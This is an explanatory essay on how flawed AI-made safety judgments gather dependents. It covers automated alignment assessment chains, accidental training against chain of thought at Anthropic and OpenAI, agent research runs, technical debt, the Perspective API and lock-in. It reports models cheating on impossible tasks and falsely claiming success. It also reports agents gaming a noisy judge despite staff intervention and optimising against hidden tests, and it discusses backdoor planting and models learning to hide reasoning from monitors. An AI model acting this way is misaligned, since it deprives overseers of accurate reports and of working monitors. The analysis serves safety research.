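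The retirement probably did little harm to safety decisions. Anthropic had included a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified among its tests of autonomy, but Opus 4.6 already scored too high for the company's benchmark thresholds to settle the question of its autonomy. The benchmark was also unusually easy to investigate, because its problems are public and a computer can rerun the tests. An evaluation of honesty would be much harder to check.

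### A chain of safety assessments

AI systems may eventually produce most of the evidence for these assessments. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute, describes how this could mislead developers even if no AI is trying to deceive them.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a series of AI agents. Agent N works with people to align its successor, Agent N+1, and this work ends in an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate, based on all the evidence, of whether the next model is safe to deploy. They define a safe model as one that is not *scheming*, or strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is favorable enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. Every assessment after the first therefore depends indirectly on all the earlier ones.

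The argument concerns the possibility that everyone makes an honest mistake and the result looks convincing. It assumes that the first agent is not scheming, and it leaves out cases where alignment research fails and the developers know it.

One premise is that alignment research includes many of what Bowkis and colleagues call *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear standard of success and which people systematically misjudge. Developers can't safely test whether a powerful model would do serious harm by giving it the chance. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then decide how much they can infer about the powerful model from the results. Even automated attack testing requires decisions about which behaviours to look for and how to interpret a conversation.

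Scientists have often been wrong on this sort of question. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an ether, and they gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. They were able to correct the error because they could keep testing the idea at little risk. In alignment, developers might deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error in its assessment.

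Bowkis and colleagues then argue that people will find AI mistakes harder to spot than human ones. Training rewards research that reviewers approve of, so it removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to check for. An agent might, for example, name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents write far more than people can read carefully, and they may eventually rely on arguments that no person can follow.

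Bowkis and colleagues cite impossible coding tasks as evidence of errors in current models. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on these tasks 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. These figures show that models will cheat when they can't succeed, but they are weaker evidence of subtle errors of judgment. The researchers acknowledge that people can easily catch many of today's mistakes.

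Errors in separate findings tend to occur together because copies of one model share weights and training data, their human reviewers share biases, and research papers share methods. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all find Agent N+1 safe but all assume the same theory of how models behave.

As an invented example, suppose a developer starts with even odds that the model is scheming, and each of ten papers halves those odds. If the papers were independent, they would reduce the probability to about 0.1%. But suppose they all share a theory that has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the papers are worthless and the probability returns to 50%. The probability of scheming is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%. A developer who treats the papers as independent therefore underestimates the risk by a factor of about 50, even if no paper contains a mistake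 other than the shared theory.

Many conclusions can also fail at once. If Agent N+1 learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would need rechecking. Developers already ask one model to check the assessment of another from the same family. According to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Claude Mythos reviewed Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.7 and found it fair, if a little mild in places. Buck Shlegeris suggested giving the reviewer deliberately unreasonable versions of the assessment to see whether it would object.

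Finally, agents will at some point design the measures that other agents optimise for. People currently design them. One example is "performance gap recovered", which measures how far a strong model can progress when a weaker one supervises its training. Bowkis and colleagues expect measures designed by AIs to contain more flaws that people miss, and every project that optimises for such a measure would then inherit its flaws. A single AI-made safety judgment could acquire the most dependents this way, because people tend to question results much more often than the measures behind them.

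### Will people discount what AIs produce?

A reader of the paper replied that people will know AI research contains errors, even if they can't say where, so they will trust each result less and stay closer to what they believed before. On this view, the main harm is wasted effort. Developers might have millions of AI-written papers that look as good as human ones, but learn only as much from them as from a few thousand papers by people. Another participant in the discussion agreed that knowing how much to trust AI research was probably a central problem, and suggested software that shows when several projects share a dataset or an assumption.

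The reply is right that a general discount helps. In the example with ten papers, suppose the developer gives each paper half the usual weight, so two papers halve the odds. The estimated probability of scheming is then about 3%, fairly close to the correct 5%. But with 100 papers, the same discount gives an estimate below one in a quadrillion, while the correct figure is still about 5% because all the papers depend on the same theory. To avoid this, the developer would have to set a minimum estimate that no number of papers could lower. That would be safe, but it would make most of the research useless, as predicted in the reply.

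Doubt about a result also gets lost when people or programs act on it. A researcher may believe that a grader is only probably reliable, but the training run still uses its scores as they are. A company that is 70% confident in an evaluation must still either release the model or hold it back. Staff who join later see a released model and a pass mark, and may never learn about the doubt.

### Agents that designed their own measures

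A team at Arcadia Impact that studies automated alignment research has seen agents design their own measures on a small scale. In each run, four to six Claude agents typically worked for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred findings. A hidden test scored every submission, a leaderboard displayed the scores, and the agents could read one another's work.

In one run, the agents had to plant a *backdoor* (a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger) in a model and make it survive further fine-tuning without damaging the model's general ability. The hidden test fine-tuned each submitted model in one fixed way, then checked whether the backdoor still worked. The agents reached the top score almost immediately. Without being asked, they then devised harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and found a way to plant backdoors that random fine-tuning did not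 remove. Arcadia Impact considers this by far the most successful of the three runs it describes. It got similar results when it repeated the run with one fewer agent.

The inadequate measure here came from the human researchers, and the agents replaced it with better ones. That counts against assuming that measures designed by AIs will be worse. However, the agents' measures were only more demanding versions of a test with a clear result, since a backdoor either survives or it doesn't. Bowkis and colleagues are worried about qualities like honesty, where it is harder to confirm that a new measure is an improvement. The staff also found the agents' reports increasingly hard to understand. For example, the title of one late submission included the phrase "completes the keying x meta 2x2".

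Another run went badly because a language model did the scoring. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had worked out that the judge's scores were noisy, so they kept submitting the same text, hoping for a lucky score. They continued even after staff stepped in, because their original instructions were to get the highest score. A repeat with a different Claude model and no intervention ended in much the same way. Another team using the leaderboard to choose the best post would have been relying on luck.

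Arcadia Impact's experience also suggests that people don't discount AI work very accurately. In a third run, on teaching a model invented concepts, scores rose steadily and the researcher in charge reported that it had gone well. The team later looked at "check-ins", in which it copies an agent's conversation partway through and questions the copy about its aims. One agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, another was optimising directly against the hidden test, and a third had submitted more than ten near-duplicates to exploit random variation. In the repeat of the blog post run, the researcher made the opposite mistake and dismissed the whole run, although one restarted agent had done some real research until it lost first place. The check-ins aren't fully reliable either, since an agent can lie and the questions may influence its answers.

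### Rewards that depended on the reasoning

Anthropic and OpenAI have both discovered that a monitor they were already using relied on a false belief about their training. Errors in training software had caused the problem, and both companies released several models before they found out. Neither case involved an AI system wrongly judging something to be safe, but a flawed AI-made safety judgment could also go unnoticed through several releases.

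One way to monitor a model is to read its chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. This works best if training never rewards or penalises the model for what its reasoning contains. If a grader sees a plan to cheat and lowers the score, the model may learn to cheat without writing down the plan. Developers could then no longer infer much from reasoning that looks clean.

Anthropic has run into this problem several times. The earliest case in Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* is Claude Opus 4. Graders could see its reasoning, apparently because the company's priorities about preventing this were unclear. In December 2025, Anthropic updated its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it was still refraining from training on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). A technical error then exposed the reasoning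 of the next model, Opus 4.6, in under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. The company noticed this error and disclosed it in the model's system card.

A much larger error was affecting the same model. Anthropic disclosed it on 7 April 2026 as one of several mistakes it had identified while developing Mythos Preview. The code that calculated rewards had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes all involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

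Opus 4.6 had come out by 6 February, so at least two months passed between its release and the disclosure. The detection lag began earlier, when the faulty training started, and ended sometime before 7 April. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* notes that Opus 4.7, released later in April, still had the same error in 7.8% of its episodes. Readers of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* added that Opus 4.8 was affected too, though much less.

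Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret task without a monitor noticing, the success rate in cases with long reasoning rose from about zero to 3.8%. The error might have caused this, or the model might just be more capable. Opus 4.8 is a rough comparison, because the error affected far less of its training. It did not differ significantly from Opus 4.7 on SHADE-Arena or in tests of how well monitors can follow its reasoning, which is mildly reassuring, but the two models differ in other ways. Opus 4.8 also had less control over its written reasoning than other recent Claude models, which is good for monitoring and might be because the error affected less of its training.

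Another reader argued that the error was harmless because the reward for an office task should depend only on whether the model completes it. Others replied that a grader could easily mark a model down for stating that it intended to cheat. Anthropic says the reward code sometimes included *preference models*, which score answers by general quality, and this supports the second view.

Anthropic had to change few of its conclusions, mainly because few depended on this monitor. The company's risk update doesn't treat written reasoning as a reliable way to detect harmful intentions, and relies more on audits, other monitoring and experience with earlier models. Redwood Research makes the same point, and adds that keeping the written reasoning readable was therefore not a top priority for the company. A company whose safety argument depended on written reasoning would have had far more to recheck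 after the same error.

Redwood Research estimates, admitting some guesswork, that one person would have found the larger error in a few hours when it first affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Someone could have looked at 100 random examples of what the graders were receiving. If an error affects 8% of cases, the chance that none of the 100 examples contains it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have missed the smaller error at least 99% of the time. For rare errors, Redwood suggests changing only the reasoning in many samples and checking automatically whether the reward changes.

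### What OpenAI rechecked

According to Redwood Research's review of an incident at OpenAI, graders could read the chain of thought during some of the reinforcement learning for several models. The affected models ranged from GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. GPT-5.1 was out by November 2025 and GPT-5.4 by mid-March 2026, so the error went unnoticed through roughly four months of releases. OpenAI found the error when it built a system to detect this kind of training automatically and used it to scan past runs.

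OpenAI first compared the scores of a grader that could see the model's reasoning with those of one that couldn't. The two agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see the reasoning but had slightly different instructions. OpenAI then looked at a measure of how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, which had stayed fairly constant over the affected parts of training. The measure was also unchanged when OpenAI reran GPT-5.4 Instant's training without the error. It didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the evidence about that model is less direct.

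OpenAI also trained models with graders that could see the models' reasoning, to find out how much exposure it takes to change that reasoning. Various amounts of this training did not change the properties the researchers measured, and all but one of the experiments involved more affected samples than any released model. OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have had a substantial effect.

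Shlegeris, who wrote the review, mostly agrees. He estimates that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying these models. It rules out a large effect on the reasoning, which had been plausible before the investigation. His remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for OpenAI's measurements to detect. He thinks two graders with different instructions might disagree 3% of the time, so comparing them could not reveal a 1% difference caused by the reasoning.

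Shlegeris describes one way this could go wrong. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered its score only in those attempts. That would be about 15 attempts per million across the training run (the review gives 150, apparently a multiplication error). Over a long enough run, the model might still learn to leave such thoughts out, while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same and the general measure did not detect the change. Shlegeris guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Even a tiny fraction of that could exceed the amount of training in most published research on how quickly models learn to hide their reasoning.

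A model that had learned this would probably still reveal a damaging plan when it tried to carry it out. Shlegeris is more concerned that developers would lose early evidence that the model had bad aims. They would then judge it safer than it was and use that judgment when they assessed its successors. He also thinks other influences could matter more than this accident, including training on earlier models' outputs and the indirect effects of rewarding final answers.

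How reassuring the investigation is depends partly on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. Some of its statements rest on unpublished evidence, and the scale of its reinforcement learning is a commercial secret. OpenAI gave Redwood an early draft and added answers to the reviewers' most important questions. Shlegeris finds the result very reasonable if he assumes the missing details are favourable, but says it would not convince someone who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively.

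Redwood Research had relied on OpenAI's training being free of this error. In its earlier article on Anthropic, Redwood praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning from being optimised, and guessed that OpenAI's models revealed considerably more of their thinking than Anthropic's did. The guess may still be right, but anyone who had cited the comparison now had to check it again.

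## Is the growing cost a form of technical debt?

Software engineers call a similar problem *technical debt*, meaning the extra work that a shortcut in a system's design creates later. They have discussed it for more than thirty years, and researchers have recently extended the idea to AI safety. The idea explains well how later work comes to depend on a judgment, but it is less useful when nobody knows that the judgment is wrong.

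### Principal and interest

The comparison comes from *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), a report by the programmer Ward Cunningham on building investment software. Cunningham likened releasing first-time code to going into debt. A little debt gets the product out sooner and does no harm if the team soon repays it by rewriting the code. Until then, every minute spent on code that isn't quite right counts as interest, which can eventually bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

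Martin Fowler, who writes about software design, gives a numerical example in *Technical Debt* (2019). A new feature would take four days to add to a clearly organised program but takes six because the code is muddled. The two extra days are the *interest*, and the five days it would take to clean up the code are the *principal*. Cleaning up first takes longer if only one feature is added (nine days in all instead of six), but it saves a day if three are added (17 instead of 18).

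Reversal cost corresponds to the principal, because it is the work needed to put things right. In Fowler's example, the principal stays at five days however many features the team adds, and only the total interest grows. With a flawed safety judgment, the principal itself grows, as it does when a borrower adds unpaid interest to a loan, because each new dependent is one more thing to redo or recheck. Suppose the honesty grader in the hypothetical case takes two days to correct and each dependent takes three days to repair. Reversal takes two days on the day the company approves the grader and 32 days once it has ten dependents.

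The debt may also carry no interest. Muddled code slows down the people who work on it, so they soon learn that something is wrong. A grader that favours long answers doesn't slow anyone down, and it may even speed up the company's work by passing models that a better grader would have failed. The company can therefore build up a large principal without the daily delays that lead programmers to clean up their code.

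### How tools come to depend on one another

The best-known account of debt in AI systems is *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), by engineers at Google. In ordinary software, a compiler can trace which pieces of code depend on others. Tools that do this for data are much less common, so engineers can build long chains of data dependencies without noticing. Three of the patterns the paper describes apply directly to safety tools.

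One is the *undeclared consumer*, a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the people who maintain the model. This usually happens because the output is in a shared file or log, and engineers with a deadline use whatever signal is easiest to get. In the hypothetical case, the honesty grader writes its scores to a log, and another team starts using them to decide which conversations human reviewers should read. The grader's maintainers don't know this, so they won't warn the other team when they correct the grader, or include that team when they estimate the cost of withdrawing it.

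A *correction cascade* begins when engineers have a model for one problem and quickly adapt it to a slightly different one by training a second model, which takes the first one's output and learns a small correction. Any later change to the first model then alters the second one's input. After several such layers, the system can reach what Sculley and colleagues call an "improvement deadlock", in which making any one part more accurate makes the whole less accurate.

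Safety filters are prone to this kind of layering. Suppose a filter lets through too many dangerous chemistry texts, and engineers train a second filter on whatever the first one passes. The second filter blocks too many harmless textbooks, so they add a third model to let those through. Repairing the first filter would then involve all three models, because the other two would receive a different mix of texts from the one they were trained on, and their mistakes would change in untested ways. Adding a line to a prompt, as OpenAI did against GPT-5.5's goblins, is a mild version of the same habit, because it corrects the output without fixing the cause.

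The third pattern is *entanglement*, which Sculley and colleagues summarise as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model that combines several inputs learns how much weight to give each one based on the others. If one input changes, the best weights for the rest may change too. The same applies to settings, data selection and nearly every other choice in training.

A monitor tuned to one grader's scores shows how this makes a correction disruptive. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm whenever an answer scores below 60 for honesty. Engineers chose 60 because honest answers in their trials, most of them long, nearly always scored above 65. Then someone fixes the grader so that it no longer gives long answers ten undeserved points. Many honest answers now score between 55 and 60 and set off the alarm, so improving the grader has made the monitor worse. Sculley and colleagues warn that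 a threshold set by hand may become invalid when the model behind it changes, and that a system that has adapted to a badly calibrated signal will perform worse when somebody silently corrects the signal.

Combining several tools doesn't necessarily help. A group of models often works well because its members make different mistakes. Sculley and colleagues point out that improving one member can make the group less accurate if that member's remaining errors overlap more with the others' errors. If a company replaced an old monitor with a more accurate one built on the same model as its second monitor, the two together might catch less misbehaviour than before.

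All of this comes from engineers' experience at one company. Sculley and colleagues don't measure how often these patterns occur or how much extra work they cause, and they say that technical debt provides no strict metric that a team could track over time.

### A toxicity scorer with many dependents

Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, has had many of these problems on a large scale. Since 2017 it has used a trained classifier to score text for toxicity from 0 to 1. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. They left out 18 general critiques and sorted the rest by use.

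| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Tested as a system in its own right | 83 |
| Scoring language models' outputs or the prompts used to test them | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |

The 90 papers on filtering and on testing language models relied on something very close to an AI-made safety judgment, because a classifier labeled text as acceptable or unacceptable and researchers acted on those labels.

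Jigsaw retrained the classifier from time to time, which was reasonable because slurs and coded language change. But it published no version numbers or change log, and users could not stay on an old version. Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) measured the consequences in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* by rescoring a standard set of prompts. Hartmann and colleagues report that in this test about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Some individual scores changed a lot. For example, the score of a sentence that introduced an interview with the comedian David Cross and included a crude joke rose from 0.03 to 0.57.

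Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known toxicity benchmark. Pozzobon and colleagues found that the shift varied across models, so no single correction could convert the old results. Researchers who wanted a fair comparison had to score the old outputs again. The update to the scorer, even if justified, had created work for people Jigsaw had no way to identify.

Reuse at several stages also hid the classifier's mistakes. In an early evaluation, Jigsaw found that Perspective rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. A developer who filtered training data with a classifier like that would remove many ordinary sentences about gay people, and the resulting model would produce fewer of them. If the developer then tested the model with the same classifier, the mistake would improve the model's score. Hartmann and colleagues say that Perspective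 supplied labels, filtered data and graded models, so its errors raised scores on the tests that should have exposed them.

The survey counts papers at one point in time and does not show how quickly they accumulated, or how many would reach a different conclusion if the work were repeated with a better tool. Hartmann and colleagues are also advocating that researchers build and run their own measuring tools. Even so, theirs is the most complete list of papers that depend on any automated safety scorer covered here. Producing it took a systematic search of the literature, which finds only published users and would miss a company that had filtered a dataset with Perspective and never said so.

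### What the 2026 reviews found

Research on technical debt in AI has grown a good deal since 2015, but little of it examines this kind of hidden dependence. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies selected from 1,351 search results. It identifies 31 types of debt and links them to six safety concerns and 12 security concerns.

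Data debt, such as poor or undocumented training data, was the most common type and appeared in 27 of the 60 studies. Glue code, written to connect components that were never designed to work together, appeared in 18, and inadequate testing in 17. Hidden feedback loops, in which a model's outputs influence its own future inputs, appeared in nine. Only six studies covered undeclared consumers, and four covered correction cascades.

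Those last two figures both include the 2015 paper by Sculley and colleagues, which leaves only five other studies on undeclared consumers and three on correction cascades. Tukur and colleagues also define a correction cascade more loosely, as any fix that causes a new defect elsewhere. And the figures count how many papers discuss a problem, which is a poor guide to how often it happens. The review doesn't show whether hidden dependence is rare, or common but hard to study because it is hidden.

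There is even less evidence about AI agents. In *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026), Tukur and several of the same colleagues work out what each of the 31 types would look like in a system of agents that share memory, use tools and act on one another's results. They predict inconsistent memories, fragile coordination and failures that spread from one agent to the next. These predictions are plausible, and an obvious place to test them is the forum that Chen and colleagues gave their automated researchers, where agents reused one another's code. But Tukur and colleagues reasoned from an existing list and did not measure the debt in working systems.

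*Watts and Debts of Agentic Frameworks* (2026) proposes to collect such data. It is a registered report, a study whose plan is published before its results. The plan is to look for *self-admitted* debt, places where developers acknowledge a poor solution in code comments, change notes or lists of known problems. The paper states that no earlier study had done this for agent systems, and predicts that design, configuration and data dependency problems will be the most common. This is a sensible way to count known shortcuts, but it can't find a flawed judgment that everyone on the team believes is sound.

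According to *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (2026), a review of software development with language models, researchers studying technical debt in AI have mainly looked at how organisations build and run their models, and less at what happens when other projects build on the models' output. Most of the work that depends on an AI-made safety judgment would be in those other projects.

### AI safety debt

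In *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* (2026), Wallich and Douglas apply the idea of technical debt directly to safety work. They define *AI safety debt* as the cost of closing the accumulated gaps between the safety approach an AI system has and the one it needs. They argue that this debt is growing quickly in the most advanced systems, because developers racing to release new abilities often choose safety measures that won't work on more capable and less transparent models.

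The principal is the work needed to close the gaps. It can grow because the approach a system needs keeps changing, which has no close equivalent in Fowler's example. A filter on a chatbot's replies might be adequate while the chatbot only writes text. Once the same model can send emails and run programs, the developer also needs a way to check its actions, so a gap has opened even though the filter works as well as before.

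Suppose the developer adds another filter for each new ability and never redesigns the original safeguards. An eventual overhaul then becomes harder for two reasons: the new abilities raise the standard the safeguards have to meet, and the added filters leave more to replace or retest. Only the buildup of filters involves dependents, and it closely resembles a correction cascade. The developer could prevent this buildup by rebuilding the safeguards when the model first gains tools, but could keep the standard from rising only by holding back the new abilities.

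Wallich and Douglas give four reasons why safety debt is harder to manage than ordinary technical debt. A system's abilities and the settings in which people use it change unpredictably. Closing a safety gap may require solving an open scientific problem. Most of the harm falls on third parties. Finally, adversaries or AI systems themselves may deliberately exploit a gap.

Their remedy is a register of "debt cards", structured records that link each safety claim to its evidence and to the decisions the organisation has based on the claim. They want staff to collect known gaps from the bottom up, predict how the evidence will weaken as conditions change, and state their uncertainty more clearly. The proposal doesn't require anyone to quantify the debt, which is sensible, since Fowler thinks estimates of interest and principal are pretty inaccurate even for ordinary software.

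### Where the comparison works

Technical debt is a good description of what happens once people have built on a flawed judgment, because later work makes the judgment harder to change, even when everyone agrees that the change is an improvement. In both cases, the difficulty also depends more on use than on age. Fowler notes that programmers pay interest only when they work on the muddled part of a program, so bad code that nobody touches can be left alone. Similarly, a wrong verdict on a dataset that nobody uses takes almost no work to withdraw ten years later, because nothing depends on it.

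That advice has a limit for safety tools, because a tool that depends on a flawed judgment can do damage while nobody is working on it. Engineers may avoid some work by leaving a monitor alone because it seems stable, but if it relies on a bad grader, it will keep missing dishonest answers for as long as it runs.

The comparison also helps explain why a company might reasonably put off a repair. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in a magazine for computing professionals, notes that not all reasons for taking on debt are bad. If a bias is small and the company plans to replace the grader next month, repairing every dependent now would be a poor use of time. But the company can make that choice sensibly only if it knows about the bias.

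### Debts that nobody knows about

Some programmers would limit the term "technical debt" to problems that a team takes on knowingly, as people do when they borrow money. Robert Martin argued that a mess is not a debt, and that the word should apply only when a team deliberately accepts a poor design in exchange for an early benefit. On that definition, almost no flawed AI-made safety judgment would count, because the people who act on one think it is correct.

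Fowler (2009), in *Technical Debt Quadrant*, takes a broader view that separates deliberate from inadvertent debt and prudent from reckless debt. A good team can take on debt that is both prudent and inadvertent, for example by writing clean code and realising a year later what the design should have been. Fowler considers this inevitable but says he can't think of a financial equivalent. The honesty grader could belong in this category if the AI system tested it carefully but didn't think to vary length.

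Cunningham's own explanation of his metaphor is also closer to the case of AI-made safety judgments than the usual version is. In a 2009 video, transcribed as *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, he says he was describing programs that reflected his team's partial understanding at the time. The team repaid the debt by changing the program as it learned more. He rejects the idea that debt means writing poor code now and planning to do a good job later.

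So Cunningham's debt can begin with a mistake made in good faith. But his team expected to learn from using the software, and their work got slower wherever the program didn't match their new understanding. A company that has approved a grader has no similar reason to recheck it. It may use the grader for years without learning anything about honesty, because its only evidence about honesty is the grader's scores. The detection lag then depends on when somebody decides to check the grader.

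### Repairs that nobody knows how to make

Fowler's five-day cleanup assumes that a competent programmer knows what clean code would look like, and safety researchers often lack that kind of knowledge. The company can at least retrain a failed honesty grader on answers of varied length. But if it wrongly judged that a certain method reliably reveals a model's hidden goals, withdrawing that judgment might leave it with no method for finding them.

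The principal is then unknown, so comparing it with the interest makes little sense. The company can still limit the damage by using the model less, or by relying on safeguards that don't require knowledge of its goals. Both measures reduce the use it gets from the model, and that lost use is part of the reversal cost. Even if a better AI system finds the missing repair before long, the company has to decide what to do with its existing models until then.

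### When other people bear the cost

A team that writes muddled code usually has to work with it later, so it has some reason to clean it up. Safety debt weakens that incentive because much of the harm falls on others. A company that discovers a flaw in its honesty grader would pay for the whole repair, but much of the harm from misleading answers has fallen on its users. The cheapest decision for the company could therefore be the wrong one for everyone else.

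A manager who hears that a product carries some safety debt might be less worried than the engineer intended. In *Bad code isn’t Technical Debt, it’s an unhedged Call Option* (2010), the programmer Steve Freeman passes on Chris Matts's objection that managers often regard debt as a good thing. Executives may have to take on more of it because it improves the company's finances, and tax rules sometimes reward them for it.

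### Costs that arrive all at once

Matts's alternative, the *call option*, also describes sudden costs better. The seller of a call option receives a fee, called the premium, and in return must supply something at an agreed price if the buyer asks for it. If the buyer never asks, the seller keeps the premium and loses nothing. The option is *unhedged* when the seller doesn't already own the thing. If the price then rises sharply and the buyer asks for it, the seller has to buy it at the new price and may face a huge loss.

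Freeman argues that writing hasty, untested code is like selling an unhedged call option. InfoQ's *Is Unhedged Call Options a Better Metaphor for Bad Code?* (2014) quotes him as saying that options are a better model than debt "because they capture the unpredictability of what we do". A programmer who adds a feature without cleaning up benefits immediately, as an option seller does by collecting the premium, and comes out ahead if nobody ever needs to change that code. Sculley and colleagues mention an extreme example, the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code that had been harmless until something triggered it behaved unexpectedly.

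Reversal can similarly become much harder all at once, for two reasons. Sometimes a single new dependent is far larger than all the earlier ones. Removing the influence of the faulty goblin reward was a matter of changing rewards and data until OpenAI began training GPT-5.5, when it came to involve a whole new model. In other cases, the dependents have been there for years, and an outside event makes everyone deal with them at the same time. For example, Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. After that date, nobody will be able to rescore an old dataset with Perspective, so Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million pieces of text to preserve some basis for comparison.

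The option is an imperfect model too. Its seller knows the contract exists and can look up the price and expiry date, while a company with an undetected flaw has no such information about its flaw. Debt is a better model of how dependents gradually accumulate, and the option is a better model of the uncertainty about when, or whether, the company will face the cost. Someone estimating reversal cost needs to consider both, because a smooth curve fitted to the past few months could badly underestimate the cost on the day after a new training run begins.

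### Gaps and wrong judgments

Wallich and Douglas define AI safety debt in terms of gaps between the safety work a company has done and the work it needs to do. A wrong judgment is a false belief that the work is adequate, together with everything people have built on that belief. The two often occur together, but a company can have either alone. It may know that it has no reliable test for honesty and build nothing that assumes one. Or it may have a test, a pass mark and a release policy, all relying on a grader that doesn't measure honesty.

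Staff fill in a debt card to record a gap they recognise, so a judgment that everyone trusts won't normally get one. When the company approved the grader in the hypothetical case, nobody knew it preferred long answers, so nobody could have written a card about that. But somebody could have written one that day to record that an AI system had approved the grader and that no person had checked its scores.

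The card would also be useful after someone discovered the flaw. Because it connects a claim with its evidence and with the decisions based on it, staff could trace the discredited grader to the release policy. They might still miss the team that took scores from the log, since a card lists only the decisions that somebody thought to write down. To find that team, the company would need a record of what each tool and training run had actually used.

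## Can policies lock a flawed judgment in?

A company with complete records might still keep the honesty grader after learning that it favours long answers. By then the release policy refers to the grader, engineers know how to interpret its scores, and two years of results use its scale. Economists and political scientists have argued since the 1980s about why early choices last and how often the result is an avoidable mistake.

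### Path dependence and lock-in

A process is *path-dependent* if events in its distant past, including accidents, have an important influence on where it ends up. The economist Paul David popularized the idea in a 1985 article on the QWERTY keyboard. In his account, typists trained on QWERTY because most typewriters had it, and manufacturers kept building QWERTY typewriters because typists knew the layout. This cycle kept out August Dvorak's rival layout, which David considered far better.

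*Lock-in* is a state in which an early choice persists because it has become too hard to leave, even if a better option exists. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In the model, chance events can lock an economy into one technology. That technology isn't necessarily the most efficient, and ordinary taxes or subsidies don't easily displace it.

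Economists use the term *increasing returns* for this pattern, in which each step makes the next step in the same direction more attractive. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, lists the four conditions that Arthur thought produce it, and all four could apply to the honesty grader whether or not it measures honesty. Set-up costs are high, so a company that has paid to build one grader would rather reuse it than build another. Engineers also learn from using it, for example which scores usually mean trouble. Coordination matters because teams can compare results only if they use the same grader. Finally, a team that expects everyone else to choose this grader will choose it too, to avoid being left with a tool that nobody maintains.

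### Drawing balls from an urn

The *Pólya urn* is a simple model of how an early accident can have a lasting effect. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The balls could stand for projects at a company with two honesty graders, red and black. Each new project uses the same grader as a randomly chosen earlier project.

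The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red rises to 2/3. After another red it rises to 3/4. The probability of three reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4, which is twice the chance of tossing three heads in a row.

Three lucky draws for red have left the urn with four red balls and one black. Red's expected share stays at 80% however long the drawing continues, and the probability that red ends up with more than half is 15/16, or about 94%.

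Later draws matter much less. With four red balls and one black, drawing black cuts red's share from 80% to 67%. With 80 red and 20 black, it cuts red's share only to 79%. Making the colours equal again would take three more black balls in the first case and 60 in the second.

The urn model leaves out any comparison between the two colours, which matters because engineers can compare graders and might switch to the better one. Pierson also points out that an urn can settle at any mixture, whereas many social processes probably have only two stable outcomes, such as everyone using one standard or everyone using the other.

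### Is harmful lock-in rare?

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that people often treat any lasting effect of history as a mistake. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence, according to whether the outcome is worse than an alternative and whether anyone could have known that and done something about it.

| Degree | Effect of the early choice | Example with the honesty grader |
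|---|---|---|
| First | It lasts but does no harm | Two graders are equally accurate, and the company keeps the one it tried first |
| Second | It turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known | The grader fails on a kind of conversation that did not exist when the company approved it |
| Third | It is worse than an alternative that people know about, or could have known about, and could feasibly adopt | Staff know of a better grader that is worth the cost of switching, but each team waits for the others |

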